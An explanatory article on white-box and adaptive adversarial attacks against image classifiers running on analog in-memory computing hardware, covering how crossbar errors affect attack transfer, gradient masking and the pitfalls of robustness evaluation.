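# Adaptive and non-adaptive white-box attacks on neural networks that run on noisy or inexact hardware

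## What do "white-box" and "adaptive" mean when a network runs on special hardware?

A neural network that classifies an image correctly can misclassify it after a change too small for a person to notice. An attacker can search for such a change, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. To measure how well a network resists these attacks, they attack it and count the images it still classifies correctly.

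Most of these measurements take place on ordinary computers, where the network's arithmetic is exact or close to it. Some newer chips instead use analog in-memory computing, which stores the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as electrical properties of memory devices and multiplies by passing current through them. This saves the time and energy that a conventional processor uses to move weights to and from memory, but the products are slightly wrong. An attack computed on a digital copy of the network (the same weights in exact or floating-point arithmetic) may therefore fail on the chip. Whether that failure makes the chip safer depends on what the attacker knew and where the attack ran, and the usual terms leave both unclear.

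### The budget and the standard attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. To keep the problem meaningful, Carlini and colleagues require the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′ to stay within a small perturbation budget ε. For images, this distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. Pixels commonly have 256 brightness levels, so papers often give ε in units of 1/255, and a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker shift each pixel by one level. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't face this limit, but argue that a network that fails within the budget will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

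The attack that recurs throughout this literature is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and θ denotes the network's weights. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the pixel by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest value that is between x − ε and x + ε and also between 0 and 1. If ε is 2/255 and α is 1/255, a pixel that starts at level 100 and takes three upward steps ends at 102, because the projection reverses the third step.

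Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole perturbation budget in one step and is usually weaker. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the loss has many local peaks, and PGD may settle on one that is not the highest.

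Both the loss and its gradient depend on the arithmetic that produces them, and this is where the hardware comes in.

### How a crossbar multiplies, and how it errs

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights. An analog chip does this in a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a memory device at every crossing. Each device's conductance (the ease with which it lets current through) encodes one weight, in the plain description of *RACE-AIMC* (2026). The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows and reads the result as currents at the columns:

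Iⱼ = Σᵢ VᵢGᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the voltage on row i, Gᵢⱼ is the conductance where row i meets column j, and Iⱼ is the current that leaves column j. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents in a column add up (Kirchhoff's current law). If two rows apply 0.2 and 0.1 volts to devices of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the column collects 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. A conductance cannot be negative, so chips store the positive and negative parts of each weight on separate devices. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and turn the currents back into digital numbers, with some rounding each way.

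A non-ideality is anything that moves the output away from the exact product. One source is resistance in the wires and in the circuits that drive the rows and sense the columns, which makes the current at the bottom of a column differ from the ideal sum. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, model this error as changing with the input, because the effective conductances depend on the voltages. Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, make the simpler assumption that the resistances replace the intended conductances with a different set that is the same for every input. Both groups measure the error with a non-ideality factor, which is the ideal current minus the actual current, divided by the ideal current. The factor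 averages 0.07, 0.14 and 0.26 in Roy and colleagues' three simulated crossbars, so the currents in the worst one fall short by about a quarter on average. Larger grids and less resistive devices increase the factor.

Programming noise arises when the chip writes a weight and the device's conductance ends up close to the target but not exactly on it. Bhattacharjee and Panda simulate this variation as a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the intended value. *RACE-AIMC* stresses that on real chips this error stays the same from one inference to the next. Read noise, by contrast, differs every time current flows. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024), which reports attacks on a real IBM chip, traces read noise to slow fluctuations and sudden random jumps in the conductance of the chip's phase-change memory devices.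 The paper also models output noise, which comes from the amplifiers and other circuits at the ends of the columns.

Conductances also drift after programming. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, simulate this drift in phase-change devices over periods from zero seconds to ten years and apply a global correction to keep the network usable. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, lists saturation, leakage and crosstalk as further faults in other analog designs, and notes that these errors vary between devices and shift with temperature.

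How hardware errors change over time matters to an attacker as much as how large they are. Wire resistance and programming noise make the chip compute a different function from the digital copy, but the same image still gives the same output each time. Read noise makes the output vary from pass to pass, and drift slowly changes the function, so the attacker's earlier measurements become less accurate.

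### Where the attack is computed and where it is scored

Computing an attack takes many passes through a version of the network, which may be the digital copy, an emulator (a software model of the chip with its errors) or the chip itself. Scoring the attack, which means counting the errors that the finished images cause, takes further passes, and these may go through a different version. Lammie and colleagues explicitly distinguish the platform on which they generate the adversarial images from the one on which they evaluate them. Many papers use a single label for both.

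| Computed on | Scored on | Where this pairing occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Digital copy | Digital copy | Software baselines of Roy and colleagues and of Bhattacharjee and Panda |
| Digital copy | Emulator | Non-adaptive attacks of Roy and colleagues; "SH" mode of Bhattacharjee and Panda |
| Emulator | Emulator | "Hardware-in-Loop" attacks of Roy and colleagues; "HH" mode of Bhattacharjee and Panda |
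| Emulator | Chip | Main chip experiments of Lammie and colleagues |
| Chip | Chip | Hardware-in-the-loop attacks of Lammie and colleagues |

To interpret a difference between two rows, the reader needs to know which column changed. The first two rows differ only in where the images were scored, so comparing them shows how well a fixed set of images carries over to imperfect hardware. The second and third differ in where the attacker computed, so comparing them shows how much the attacker gains by taking the hardware into account. Both can easily change at once, as in Lammie and colleagues' main comparison, where the digital platforms faced attacks computed on those same platforms while the chip faced attacks computed on its emulator. Attacks computed on the chip itself were hard enough to run that the group studied them in a separate experiment.

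### One attack, two names

In the second row of the table, the attacker has every weight of the network, runs PGD on the digital copy and submits the finished images to a simulated crossbar. Roy and colleagues call this attack white-box because the attacker knows all the weights, and non-adaptive because the attacker knows nothing about the analog hardware. Bhattacharjee and Panda call it black-box, and use "white-box" only for attacks whose images are computed with the loss of the crossbar version of the network.

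Each usage has a textbook definition behind it. For Mucsányi and colleagues, an attack is white-box when the adversary knows the architecture and the weights, which fits Roy and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues ask for full knowledge of the underlying system. If the chip belongs to the system, an attacker who has never heard of the chip does not qualify, and Bhattacharjee and Panda's label makes sense. The confusion has consequences for anyone who reads only abstracts. Roy and colleagues' abstract reports a gain of up to 35.34 percentage points in accuracy under "white box PGD", and this is the very attack that the other group would have filed as black-box. (Klein's "white-box model" is something else again, a model of an analog chip built from knowledge of its workings, with no attacker involved.)

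It is clearer to use "white-box" for access to the network and "adaptive" for how well the attack fits what is actually deployed. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and uses gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of that defence and no restriction beyond the agreed threat model. A crossbar's errors were not designed as a defence, but the definition extends to them, so an adaptive attack is one that takes the chip into account. An attack computed on the digital copy and then tried on the chip is non-adaptive, even if it is fully white-box.

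The most direct adaptive attack is hardware-in-the-loop. At each PGD step, it runs the forward pass on the chip or its emulator and approximates the hardware's gradient with one computed in exact arithmetic, since these crossbars cannot compute gradients.

Carlini and colleagues decide what an attacker may know using Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence must hold even when its workings are public. They allow a few secrets, such as randomness drawn fresh at each inference, provided the attacker knows its distribution. A single fixed random vector added to the network's output is a poor secret, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By this standard, the individual draws of a chip's read noise may stay secret, although an attacker can average over them. Programming noise looks more like the fixed vector. It sits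 deep inside the network and is harder to extract, but Lammie and colleagues estimated the programmed conductances of their chip from measured inputs and outputs.

### Three ways to count the damage

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack. The attack success rate leaves out inputs that the network got wrong anyway: of those it classified correctly when clean, it is the share that the attack turns into errors. Bhattacharjee and Panda use a third quantity, adversarial loss, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. (It has nothing to do with the loss L in the PGD formula.)

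The three usually lead to the same conclusion on a digital network, but they can lead to different ones on a chip that lowers clean accuracy, as Roy and colleagues' results for non-adaptive white-box PGD show. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that the attack never corrects an existing error.

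| Test, budget and platform | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Adversarial loss (points) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255, digital copy | 92.44 | 19.64 | 72.80 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255, crossbar with factor 0.26 | 88.34 | 54.98 | 33.36 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255, digital copy | 71.42 | 0.24 | 71.18 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255, crossbar with factor 0.07 | 63.89 | 0.39 | 63.50 | 99.4 |

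In the CIFAR-10 rows, every measure favours the crossbar by a wide margin. In the CIFAR-100 rows, the attack defeats nearly every image on both platforms. Adversarial loss is still almost eight points lower on the crossbar, because the crossbar had less clean accuracy to lose. Bhattacharjee and Panda treat a smaller adversarial loss on hardware as a sign of greater resilience, but that inference is unsafe unless clean accuracy is reported too. The attack success rate avoids this problem, though Lammie and colleagues found that it also becomes distorted once a network's test accuracy drops below about 25%.

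### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

If a network has no random noise, then for any image and budget, either some permitted change makes the network err or none does. An evaluator wants to know the share of images for which no such change exists, because that is the network's accuracy under the best possible attack. No practical attack checks every permitted change, and PGD checks only the few points along its path.

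If the attack finds an error, the image is vulnerable. If it finds none, the image may be safe, or the search may have been poor. Because an attack can miss vulnerable images but cannot make a safe image count as vulnerable, robust accuracy under any one attack is at least as high as under the best attack, and often much higher. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs often work only for networks designed with them in mind.

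The gap between single-step and iterative attacks can be large even in software. On Bhattacharjee and Panda's software baseline for CIFAR-10, the single-step attack FGSM lowered accuracy by 58.51 points with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The iterative attack PGD lowered it by 83.97 points with a budget of 8/255, which is less than a third as large if both budgets use the same pixel scale. An evaluator who had tried only FGSM would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least 25 points.

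An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 5 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 8. Each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, but only images 9 and 10 survive both, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting results this way, and *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) describes attack ensembles that use the same rule.

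Because of read noise, a chip may classify an image correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next. The bound therefore applies to average accuracy over many passes. An evaluator who kept only the worst pass for each image would count some of the chip's ordinary errors as successful attacks. Lammie and colleagues repeated each evaluation on a noisy platform ten times and reported the mean and the spread.

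A non-adaptive attack on a chip is a search that follows the gradients of one function but is scored on another. When the attack fails, it is always possible that the search was poor. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but far from sufficient, and call an evaluation that stops there "of very limited utility".

Even an attack computed on the right system can miss adversarial examples. In gradient masking, an attack's gradients are missing, wrong or uninformative although adversarial examples exist within the budget. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) treats "obfuscated gradients", the better-known term, as one type of gradient masking. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that masking makes particular attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. The measured robust accuracy is then too high.

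## Why does an attack computed on a digital copy lose strength on the chip?

The effect of the mismatch between the digital copy and the chip is hard to trace in a full network, but it has an exact formula for a classifier that consists of a single weighted sum.

### A weighted sum with slightly wrong weights

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the products and a constant b:

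s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

A linear classifier picks the correct class whenever its score s is above zero. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε wants the score as low as possible. The pixels contribute separately, so the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by the full ε. Changing pixel i this way lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker needs to know only the sign of each weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived FGSM from this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and note that, for a linear classifier, no other change within the budget lowers the score more.

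The chip, however, holds weights w′ᵢ instead of wᵢ. An attacker who worked on the digital copy chose each direction by the sign of wᵢ, so the two attacks lower the chip's score by different amounts:

transferred attack: ε Σᵢ w′ᵢ · sign(wᵢ)

adapted attack: ε Σᵢ |w′ᵢ|

The terms are equal wherever wᵢ and w′ᵢ have the same sign. Where the hardware has flipped a sign, the transferred attack pushes that pixel the wrong way and raises the score by ε|w′ᵢ|, so it falls behind by 2ε|w′ᵢ|. Here is a case with four pixels and ε = 0.1:

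| Pixel | Assumed weight w | Deployed weight w′ | Removed by transferred attack | Removed by adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.46 | 0.52 |

If the clean input scores 0.5 on the chip, the transferred attack lowers the score to 0.04 without changing the label, while the adapted attack lowers it to −0.02 and the label flips.

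The same attack would have removed 0.65 on the digital copy, so it lost 0.19 on the chip, for two unrelated reasons. The chip's weights are smaller overall, which accounts for 0.13 of the loss and would protect the input against any attacker. The other 0.06 is lost because the attack follows directions computed on the copy, which are wrong for the chip. An attacker who knows the chip can recover this part. An evaluator who runs only the transferred attack can measure the total loss but not how much each reason contributes.

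The size of the hardware error alone is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack transfers. A crossbar that weakened every weight by exactly a quarter would leave all the signs unchanged, so an attack computed on the digital copy would still push every pixel in the best direction. Small weights change sign most easily, as those of pixels 3 and 4 did, and each change weakens the attack only slightly. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and small contributions add up. With an average weight of 0.05 and a budget of 1/255, the attack moves the score by 0.60. If all the weights were equally large and hardware errors flipped the signs of a tenth of them, the transferred attack would move the score by 0.48, and if the errors flipped half, it would not move the score at all.

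### From a weighted sum to a network

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the effect of an attack computed on a surrogate, the model the attacker has, and applied to a different target. For small changes, the target's loss grows by the dot product of the perturbation and the target's gradient. If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the summed squares) instead of each pixel, the transferred attack's effect equals the white-box attack's effect times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For the weights in the table, that cosine is 0.93. Under the per-pixel budget, the corresponding fraction is 0.46/0.52, or 0.88.

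Demontis and colleagues treat the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's as separate factors, which matches the split between 0.13 and 0.06 above. Their third factor is the variability of the loss. When the surrogate's loss has many local peaks, an attack can stop at one that the target doesn't have. PGD on a digital copy can fail in the same way if the chip's errors have moved the peak that PGD found on the copy.

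An adapted attack is never weaker than a transferred one on a linear score, but it can be weaker when the loss is curved. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with one that was also trained on adversarial images, a method called adversarial training. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images computed on itself and only 40.9% of those computed on the other network, as expected under the linear account. The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the images computed on itself and 19.6% of those computed on the ordinary network, so exact knowledge of the target gave this single-step attack no advantage.

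### The budgets at which the mismatch shows

In the four-pixel example, the adapted attack needs a budget above 0.5/5.2, or about 0.096, and the transferred attack needs one above 0.5/4.6, or about 0.109. The attacker's knowledge of the chip therefore changes the outcome only for budgets between these two values. Both attacks fail below that range and succeed above it.

A comparison between platforms has a similar window. If the digital copy also gives the clean input a score of 0.5, the digital attack needs a budget of about 0.077 to succeed on the copy and about 0.109 to succeed on the chip. At any budget in between, the chip appears to resist an attack that defeats the copy. Each image has its own window, so the chip's measured advantage at a given budget depends on how many windows contain that budget, and it disappears when the budget is above all of them.

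Simulated crossbars follow this pattern. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Roy and colleagues measured a gain of 9.90 points for their least exact crossbar under non-adaptive PGD at 1/255, but only 0.40 at 2/255. An evaluator who tests only one small budget may happen to pick the one where the hardware looks best.

### Attacks that stop at the first error

So far the attacker has used the whole budget, but many attacks stop as soon as the digital copy makes a mistake, which leaves the input just across the boundary between classes. With the same four pixels, a clean score of 0.5 on both platforms and a budget of 0.15, an attacker who raises ε gradually stops near 0.08, where the digital score is −0.02. The chip's score is still 0.13, so the chip classifies the input correctly. At 0.15, the chip's score would have dropped to −0.19. Demontis and colleagues prefer attacks that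 maximize confidence in the wrong class because they transfer better than attacks that look for the smallest sufficient change.

Early stopping is harder to spot in the Square Attack, a widely used method that needs no gradients. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) start by adding random vertical stripes to the image, shifting each colour value up or down by the full ε. The algorithm then picks a square at random, changes the shifts inside it, and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest-scoring other class. It stops at the first misclassification to save queries. The finished image therefore has a minimal score margin, even though it uses nearly the whole perturbation budget.

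The four weights show how this can happen. Let ε be 0.2, and let the clean score be 0.45 on the digital copy and 0.5 on the chip. A random search might shift pixels 1, 3 and 4 in the right direction and pixel 2 in the wrong one. On the digital copy, this lowers the score by 0.5 to −0.05, and the search stops. On the chip, the same change lowers the score by only 0.04, to 0.46. The sign attack with the same budget would have lowered the score by 0.92.

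Images from the Square Attack transfer badly. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Roy and colleagues found that these images reduced the digital copy to 9.29% accuracy but left a crossbar with a non-ideality factor of 0.14 at 73.79%. Because the Square Attack uses no gradients that the hardware could disrupt, they conclude that the crossbar protects the network by changing the inference itself. A later experiment from the same laboratory makes that protection look weaker. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran both the Square Attack and PGD on one undefended CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Each attack reduced the digital copy to less than 1% accuracy. On the crossbar with factor 0.14, accuracy was 46.27% under the Square Attack and about zero under PGD.

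Adversarial examples for the crossbar were therefore plentiful within the budget, and PGD found them without any knowledge of the hardware. The Square Attack may have missed them because it stopped at the first digital error. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two methods also change the input in different patterns. A direct test would let the Square Attack continue to its query limit after that error.

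Rounding can also undo or enlarge a small change. With two bits, a value between 0 and 1 has four possible levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If an attack moves an internal value from 0.40 to 0.45, the change disappears because both round to 1/3, but a move from 0.48 to 0.52 becomes a jump from 1/3 to 2/3. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) found that adversarial examples transferred very poorly between full-precision networks and networks with coarsely rounded values. They attribute this partly to misaligned gradients and partly to shifts caused by the rounding. Despite the poor transfer, they conclude that rounding by itself offers poor protection.

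### What the same errors cost

Hardware errors also make the network misclassify unattacked images. On IBM's real chip, Lammie and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 84.31%, 4.11 percentage points below that of the floating-point network. According to Roy and colleagues, the errors lower accuracy under attack directly but also raise it by weakening the transferred attack.

Tao and colleagues call this the push-pull effect and measured it across a range of budgets. They trained some networks on clean images and others on PGD images with a fixed training budget, then attacked them with 50-step non-adaptive PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent for a small CIFAR-10 network, first on the digital copy and then on the crossbar with factor 0.26.

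| Training | No attack | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.85 → 86.51 | 1.02 → 6.53 | about 0 → about 0 |
| PGD images, 2/255 | 84.55 → 75.98 | 69.42 → 66.26 | 16.20 → 27.79 |
| PGD images, 6/255 | 75.22 → 69.27 | 67.25 → 62.88 | 37.69 → 42.20 |

For the adversarially trained networks, the crossbar lowers accuracy at the small budget and raises it at the large one. Tao and colleagues say the hardware helps only when the attack's budget is larger than the training budget. That fits the windows described above, because adversarial training increases the smallest budget that works on most images, and so also increases the budgets at which a hardware mismatch can stop an attack from working on an image. The rule isn't exact, though, since a CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255 was still 1.91 points less accurate on this crossbar than on the digital copy when the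 attack used 8/255.

Adversarially trained networks also lost more clean accuracy on this crossbar than ordinary networks did, an average of 10.3 points against 6.4 across four architectures. The hardware error in their later layers was larger relative to the signal. Tao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads to weights around which the loss rises steeply in every direction, so a small deviation in the weights does more harm.

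The gain depends on the kind of error as well as its amount. When the group replaced the crossbar's errors with random noise of the same mean and spread in every layer, accuracy under attack rose by at most 4.85 points in networks trained at 2/255, compared with up to 11.59 points with the crossbar.

### Which images the errors hit

Average accuracy hides the fact that analog errors fall mostly on certain images. At the 2026 DATE conference on chip design, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, reported that these are the images with high loss curvature, around which the gradient of the loss changes quickly. They estimate it as

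curv(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ ∇ₓL(x + hvᵢ, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y) ‖₂

Each vᵢ is a random vector of +1s and −1s, the step h is 0.001, and n is 10. The formula shifts the image slightly in ten random directions and averages how much the gradient changes. It uses only the full-precision network and needs no information about the chip.

Sharma and colleagues simulated analog inference with IBM's software toolkit. They included three sources of error: 9-bit converters, fixed weight noise, and a model of phase-change memory with programming noise, read noise and drift. They tested every combination of the three, programmed the weights once each time and did no retraining. A failure was an image that the digital network classified correctly and the analog one did not. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups by curvature. With all three sources active, the failure rates in the lowest and highest groups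 were:

| Data set | ResNet-18, lowest (%) | ResNet-18, highest (%) | ResNet-50, lowest (%) | ResNet-50, highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 3.4 | 2.67 | 29.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.34 | 13.75 | 8.54 | 44.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 26.45 | 56.62 | 41.48 | 69.45 |
| ImageNet | 73.69 | 94.93 | 97.76 | 99.3 |

The highest-curvature group failed more often in all eight cases, and 24 times as often for the smaller network on CIFAR-10. High-curvature images were often blurred, partly hidden or taken from an unusual angle. Sharma and colleagues say that curvature still predicts failure even on ImageNet, but for the larger network the evidence is a difference between failure rates of 97.76% and 99.3%, when the simulated chip was failing on almost every image.

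Because of this pattern, an attack's success rate can be lower on a chip even if the attack is no weaker. Tao and colleagues trained and attacked one network at 2/255. Assuming the attack never corrects an existing error, its success rate was 17.9% on the digital copy and 12.8% on the crossbar, a drop of more than a quarter. But the crossbar's clean accuracy was already 8.57 points lower, and the success rate excludes images that the crossbar misclassifies without an attack. If PGD would have broken all of the images lost this way, the success rate on the remaining images would have fallen to 8.6% with no weakening of the attack.

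Sharma and colleagues used only clean images, so their results don't show whether the images misclassified because of hardware errors are also the easiest to attack. But losing fragile images cannot explain the result at 8/255, because the share of all test images that survived the attack rose from 16.20% to 27.79%, and removing images from the count cannot increase the number that survive.

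## When does hardware hide the gradient, and when does it only change it?

Hardware can defeat a gradient-based attack in two ways, both of which fit the broad definition of gradient masking. It can change the network's function, as in the four-pixel example, but leave an ordinary gradient that an attacker can follow after learning enough about the chip. It can also make the gradient of the chip's own function zero or random. PGD then has no useful direction to follow, and even an attacker who knows everything about the chip needs a different method.

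### Three types of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily causes. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose claimed resistance to white-box attacks had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which fell into three types.

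Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The inventors' own attack on this defence left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with smooth ramps when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. The converters at the edges of a crossbar on a chip also round voltages and currents to discrete levels, so a tiny change in their input usually leaves their output unchanged.

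Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, such as read noise in hardware. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random, and its inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks. The gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients before each step, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the same budget.

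Gradients can vanish or explode in long chains of computation, where many small or large factors multiply. PixelDefend cleans each image with a long series of network evaluations before classifying it, and its inventors reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% by approximating the gradient of the cleaning step. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) covers classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input. The loop weakened the gradient so much that PGD failed, but attacks using an approximate gradient still produced adversarial examples.

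The nearest match on a chip is saturation. A converter at the top of its range gives the same output for any larger input, so its derivative there is zero. The match is loose because a single saturated converter can block a gradient without a long chain of computations.

The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed figures.

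Obfuscated gradients can also weaken a defence that would otherwise work. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031. Combined with thermometer encoding, it appeared to give 80%, but the stronger attack cut this to 30%. The network had learned less because it had trained against weak attacks. The same could happen to anyone who trains a network on adversarial images computed through a chip's converters without correcting for the missing gradient.

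### Which hardware errors leave a usable gradient

The three types cover only some of a chip's errors. The table shows what each error does to the chip's own function.

| Hardware error | Effect on the chip's function | Gradient of that function |
|---|---|---|
| Wire resistance, programming noise | A different function that stays the same | Exists, but differs from the digital copy's |
| Drift | A function that changes slowly | Exists, but an old estimate becomes less accurate |
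| Rounding in converters | A staircase | Zero almost everywhere |
| Saturation | Flat outside the working range | Zero outside that range |
| Read noise | A different function at each pass | Random on one pass, informative on average |

Wire resistance and programming noise, the main errors studied in the crossbar papers, change the gradient without hiding it. If the effective conductances depend on the input voltages, as in Roy and colleagues' crossbar model, the derivative has an extra term. The attacker then needs a model of the circuit as well as a list of conductances, but the function is still smooth. Roy and colleagues also describe a changed gradient when they explain that the errors weaken transferred attacks.

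Spiking neural networks are a clearer example of a hidden gradient. They are designed for neuromorphic chips, which save energy by communicating in pulses. Each neuron adds up its inputs into a membrane potential and emits a pulse when this passes a threshold. The output steps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere else. To train such a network, researchers replace this derivative with a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth curve that resembles the step.

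An attacker needs a surrogate too, and the choice affects the measured robustness. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), attacks commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which can make them ineffective. The attack in that paper instead tries several surrogates until one succeeds. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a surrogate whose sharpness adapts during the attack. This surrogate substantially raised attack success rates across several architectures and training methods, and they conclude that earlier work significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

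Some defences change the membrane potentials that the surrogate gradient depends on. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains a network so that fewer of them fall where the surrogate gradient is nonzero. This may make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, but it also leaves less gradient for any attack that uses the same surrogate. Separating the two effects requires an attack that uses a different surrogate or none.

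### Do crossbar errors obfuscate gradients?

Bhattacharjee and Panda argue that they do. They assume that the network is close enough to linear for the loss to behave like the crossbar's output current. If errors reduce the ideal current by γ, the FGSM perturbation on the crossbar becomes

Δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ(I_ideal − γ) )

Because γ changes the gradient, the perturbation differs from the one an attacker would compute in software. Bhattacharjee and Panda draw the two perturbations as arrows. The software arrow moves an image across the boundary between classes, while the hardware arrow points in a different direction and leaves the image on the correct side.

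The equation is right, but it doesn't show that anything is hidden. In their model, each conductance Gᵢ becomes a fixed G′ᵢ, so the missing current is γ = Σᵢ Vᵢ(Gᵢ − G′ᵢ), and the derivative with respect to one input voltage is

∂(I_ideal − γ)/∂Vᵢ = Gᵢ − (Gᵢ − G′ᵢ) = G′ᵢ

An attacker who knows the altered conductances can compute the changed gradient exactly. Suppose two devices store the positive and negative parts of a weight as 20 and 18 microsiemens, and errors change the 20 to 17. The weight is the difference between them, so it changes from +2 to −1. This reverses the best direction in which to change that input, and an attacker who knows the altered value can change the input in the right direction.

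The hardware errors also move the decision boundary, and the new gradient direction matches the new boundary. If the loss were linear, the attack computed on the crossbar would be the strongest possible within the budget. Bhattacharjee and Panda's assumption of linearity therefore implies that this attack does at least as much damage as one transferred from software.

Their measurements show the reverse. The table gives adversarial loss (clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points) for PGD on a CIFAR-10 network. "Transferred" attacks are generated on the software network, and "informed" attacks use the crossbar model's loss function.

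| Platform | Transferred, 8/255 | Informed, 8/255 | Transferred, 32/255 | Informed, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 crossbars | 75.29 | 71.97 | 78.41 | 73.92 |
| 32×32 crossbars | 74.10 | 71.55 | 77.54 | 73.36 |
| 64×64 crossbars | 70.58 | 67.38 | 72.40 | 71.06 |

PGD caused a loss of 83.97 points on the digital copy at 8/255 and 86.88 points at 32/255. The informed attack did less damage than the transferred one on all three crossbar sizes at all five budgets tested, from 2/255 to 32/255.

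Bhattacharjee and Panda count the informed attack's lower losses as extra robustness, but both attacks faced the same network on the same size of crossbar, and an attacker can use either. On the 16×16 crossbars at 32/255, the transferred attack fooled the network on at least 4.5% of the test images that the network still classified correctly under the informed attack. The informed attack was therefore a weak search. Possible causes include too few steps, a step size that suited only the digital copy, and random device errors that changed between computing the attack and scoring it. Starting the informed search from the transferred image and keeping the better result would have prevented the informed attack from doing worse than the transferred one.

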